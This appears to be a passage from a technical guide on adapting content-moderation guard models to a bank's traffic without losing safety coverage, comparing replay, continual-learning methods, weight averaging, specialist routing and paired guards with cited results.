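The bank would probably gain less from LiSA than the simulation showed, because the simulation gave LiSA corrections for missed harms as well as false alarms. The bank's customers would complain about blocked messages, but someone who got help committing fraud wouldn't report it. Most of the bank's rules would therefore allow messages rather than block them, and that is a good reason to demand more evidence for those rules.

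LiSA also needs a guard that follows written rules. Kim and colleagues tested it with two general-purpose models. A guard like Qwen3Guard, which ignored the policies in DynaBench, might ignore LiSA's rules too. Class-RAG, a related system that *PolicyMem* (2026) uses for comparison, retrieves relevant examples or policy text from a library that the operator can update.

### Training with old examples mixed in

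If the guard doesn't understand the bank's jargon, the bank may have to train it. Replay adds examples of the old task to the new training data, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

In the toy guard with two weights, a few threats labelled harmful would push the weight for violent words back up, so training would have to lower the weight for financial words instead.

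Replay seems to work with surprisingly little old data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. The table shows how often attacks then produced an unsafe answer. The selected examples all showed refusals of harmful requests and were spread evenly over the categories of harm.

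| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Selected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500 examples, which is 2.5% of the new data. Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. The safety examples came from a public dataset, so an operator can try this even if the guard's developer hasn't released its training data.

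The percentages come from chat models and may not carry over to guards. Training on labelled messages continues a guard's original task, so the guard may need less replay to keep its general skills. But 500 random examples could include hardly any of a rare harm, so the bank should make sure that the mix covers every harm it cares about, using different examples from those in its frozen test set. Sangfor's cumulative retraining goes furthest in this direction.

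### Other ways to limit forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks, have developed several alternatives to plain replay. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested some of them on a chat model, Llama 2 7B. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on maths or programming. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

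| Method | Unsafe answers after maths | Unsafe answers after code | Maths solved | Code solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
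| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

The two best methods in the table keep some old examples. *Dark experience replay* also stores the logits that the model gave those examples before the new training and penalises any change in them. *A-GEM* checks whether each update would increase the loss on the stored examples and, if so, removes the part that would.

*Learning without forgetting* needs no old data because it penalises changes in the model's final internal representation of the new examples. Elastic weight consolidation either failed to protect refusals here or made it hard for the model to learn programming. The subspace penalty of Hossain and colleagues belongs to the same broad family, but nobody has compared it with simple replay on a guard model.

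Dark experience replay would suit guards well because the released guard can supply logits for any message. The bank would need examples of rare harms but wouldn't have to label them. However, the customized guard would also learn the released guard's mistakes on those examples.

Plain replay, which just mixes safety examples into the training data, may be nearly as good as dark experience replay. Alssum and colleagues repeated the maths training with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 76.7% of answers were unsafe, compared with 5.8% after plain replay and 2.3% after dark experience replay. With 50 stored examples instead of 250, the figure for dark experience replay rose only to 3.5%.

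However, the extra safety data also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. In the same setting, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A guard could likewise start to flag more harmless messages, so the replayed data should include harmless examples too.

### Averaging the old and new weights

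Another option is to fine-tune as usual and then go part of the way back. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{released}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{customized}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the released guard, and α = 1 gives the customized one. The toy guard started with weights of 3 and 0, and after four training steps had 1.5 and −1.5. At α = 0.5, the weights are 2.25 and −0.75. The threat then scores 0.56 and the complaint 0.38, so the guard classifies both correctly. The released version wrongly flagged the complaint, and the customized version missed the threat. Any α between one third and two thirds would also work.

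A real network is less predictable, because averaging its weights isn't the same as averaging its scores. The method works best when the two sets of weights are close enough that the models between them also perform well. It is easy to try, especially with LoRA, where averaging means multiplying the added weights by α. The bank could test ten values of α in an afternoon without more training, but it would need examples of rare harms to choose between them.

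The best evidence for averaging is still the image experiment described earlier, in which the averaged model beat ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar test sets. Results for MagMax, a later method for merging models, are less encouraging. MagMax compares how far each weight moved during safety training and during the new training, keeps the larger change, and scales the result. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, it prevented most of the unsafe answers but lost more programming ability than replay did. MagMax differs enough from simple averaging that this result doesn't settle how well WiSE-FT would work on a guard.

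### Adding a specialist

An operator can also train a separate model for the new skill. RouteGuard, the system in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, has five specialist models, each a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. They cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, nonviolent misconduct and social risks. A router model sends each message to one or more of them, or to none if the message looks safe. To add a new domain, the operator trains one new specialist, freezes the others, and retrains the router on 20% of the data from every domain.

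RouteGuard preserved performance on detailed harm categories better than fine-tuning a single guard on one domain after another. But the comparison favors RouteGuard, because its router was trained on old data at every step and the single guards weren't. That 20% replay is also far more than the amount that worked for chat models. A single guard trained with the same old data might have lost very little performance.

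When all the domains were available from the start, specialists made little difference. RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router had an average F1 across categories of 71.0, compared with 70.5 for a single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 8B. On two unfamiliar datasets, RouteGuard's F1 for detecting unsafe messages was 66.3, compared with 36.9 for the same Qwen3Guard and 66.1 for a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3.

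The router is the weak point, because a harmful message gets through if the router doesn't send it to any specialist, however good the specialists are. The bank could avoid this risk by having both its released guard and a finance specialist check every message.

### Running two guards together

Suppose the bank keeps the released guard at its old threshold, runs the customized guard beside it, and flags a message if either guard does. Every message that the released guard would have flagged is still flagged, so recall can't fall below the released guard's. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate, and subscripts R and C for the released and customized guards,

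$$r_{\text{either}} \ge \max(r_R,\, r_C), \qquad f_{\text{either}} \le f_R + f_C$$

The false-positive rate reaches that sum only if the guards never wrongly flag the same message. The first inequality holds separately for each kind of harm, including any the bank hasn't tested.

The earlier example of the bank's rare harms shows the effect, assuming that each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages:

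| Messages in a month | Released guard flags | Customized guard flags | Either flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 970 harmful, familiar kinds | 873 | 941 | 941–970 |
| 30 harmful, rare kinds | 27 | 15 | 27–30 |
| 999,000 harmless | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990–19,980 |

Overall recall is at least 96.8%, compared with 90% for the released guard and 95.6% for the customized one. In the worst case, false alarms double and precision falls from about 8% to 4.6%.

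An attacker has to get the same message past both the released guard and the customized one, so customization can't let through an attack that the released guard would have blocked. Harmful messages that both guards miss still get through.

The guarantee depends on keeping the old threshold. If the bank can handle only 9,990 false alarms, it may have to raise both thresholds, and the pair could then miss some of what the released guard caught. The bank should also compare the pair with a simpler option, lowering the released guard's threshold until it makes as many false alarms as the pair. Running two guards roughly doubles the computation, although with LoRA both can share one copy of the original weights.

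Flagging whatever either guard flags doesn't help an operator who customized to reduce false alarms. If the released guard flags "Your overdraft fees are killing me", the two together will too. The bank could ignore the released guard's flags in categories where its own policy is more lenient, and keep them everywhere else. It would then lose the guarantee that everything the released guard flags still gets flagged, but only in those categories.

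The bank could cut false alarms of every kind by using a second model to check only the messages that the first one flags. OpenAI does something similar internally, using small, fast classifiers to select what its slower reasoning model assesses. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the released guard's 900 correct flags and 10% of its 9,990 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 46%, but recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. Recall can never exceed the first model's, however good the second one is, so this arrangement suits a guard that flags too much.

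### Matching the change to the shift

The table lists the least invasive change that is likely to be adequate for each kind of shift. Traffic often shifts in several ways at once, and the operator may then need to combine these changes.

| What changed | Least invasive adequate change | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: harm became more or less common | Correct the scores for the new prevalence, or move the threshold | Recall is too low at any affordable false-positive rate |
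| Input mix: new messages, which the guard still ranks well | Reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic | Recall falls for some kinds of message after the reset |
| Input mix: new jargon, languages or formats that the guard ranks badly | Keep the released guard and add a second one, trained on local examples with replay | Running two guards costs too much; train one with replay and try averaging its weights with the released guard's |
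| Policy: the rules became stricter | Edit the policy text, or add a policy-reading guard beside one that has fixed categories | The guard doesn't follow the edit, and the operator has enough labels to train a specialist |
| Policy: the rules became more lenient | Edit the policy text, or ignore flags in the relaxed categories | The exceptions cut across categories; use a second model to check flagged messages |
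| Policy: many small exceptions that are hard to write in advance | Store corrections as rules, with a higher bar for rules that allow messages | The guard doesn't follow the stored rules; train it on labelled exceptions with replay |
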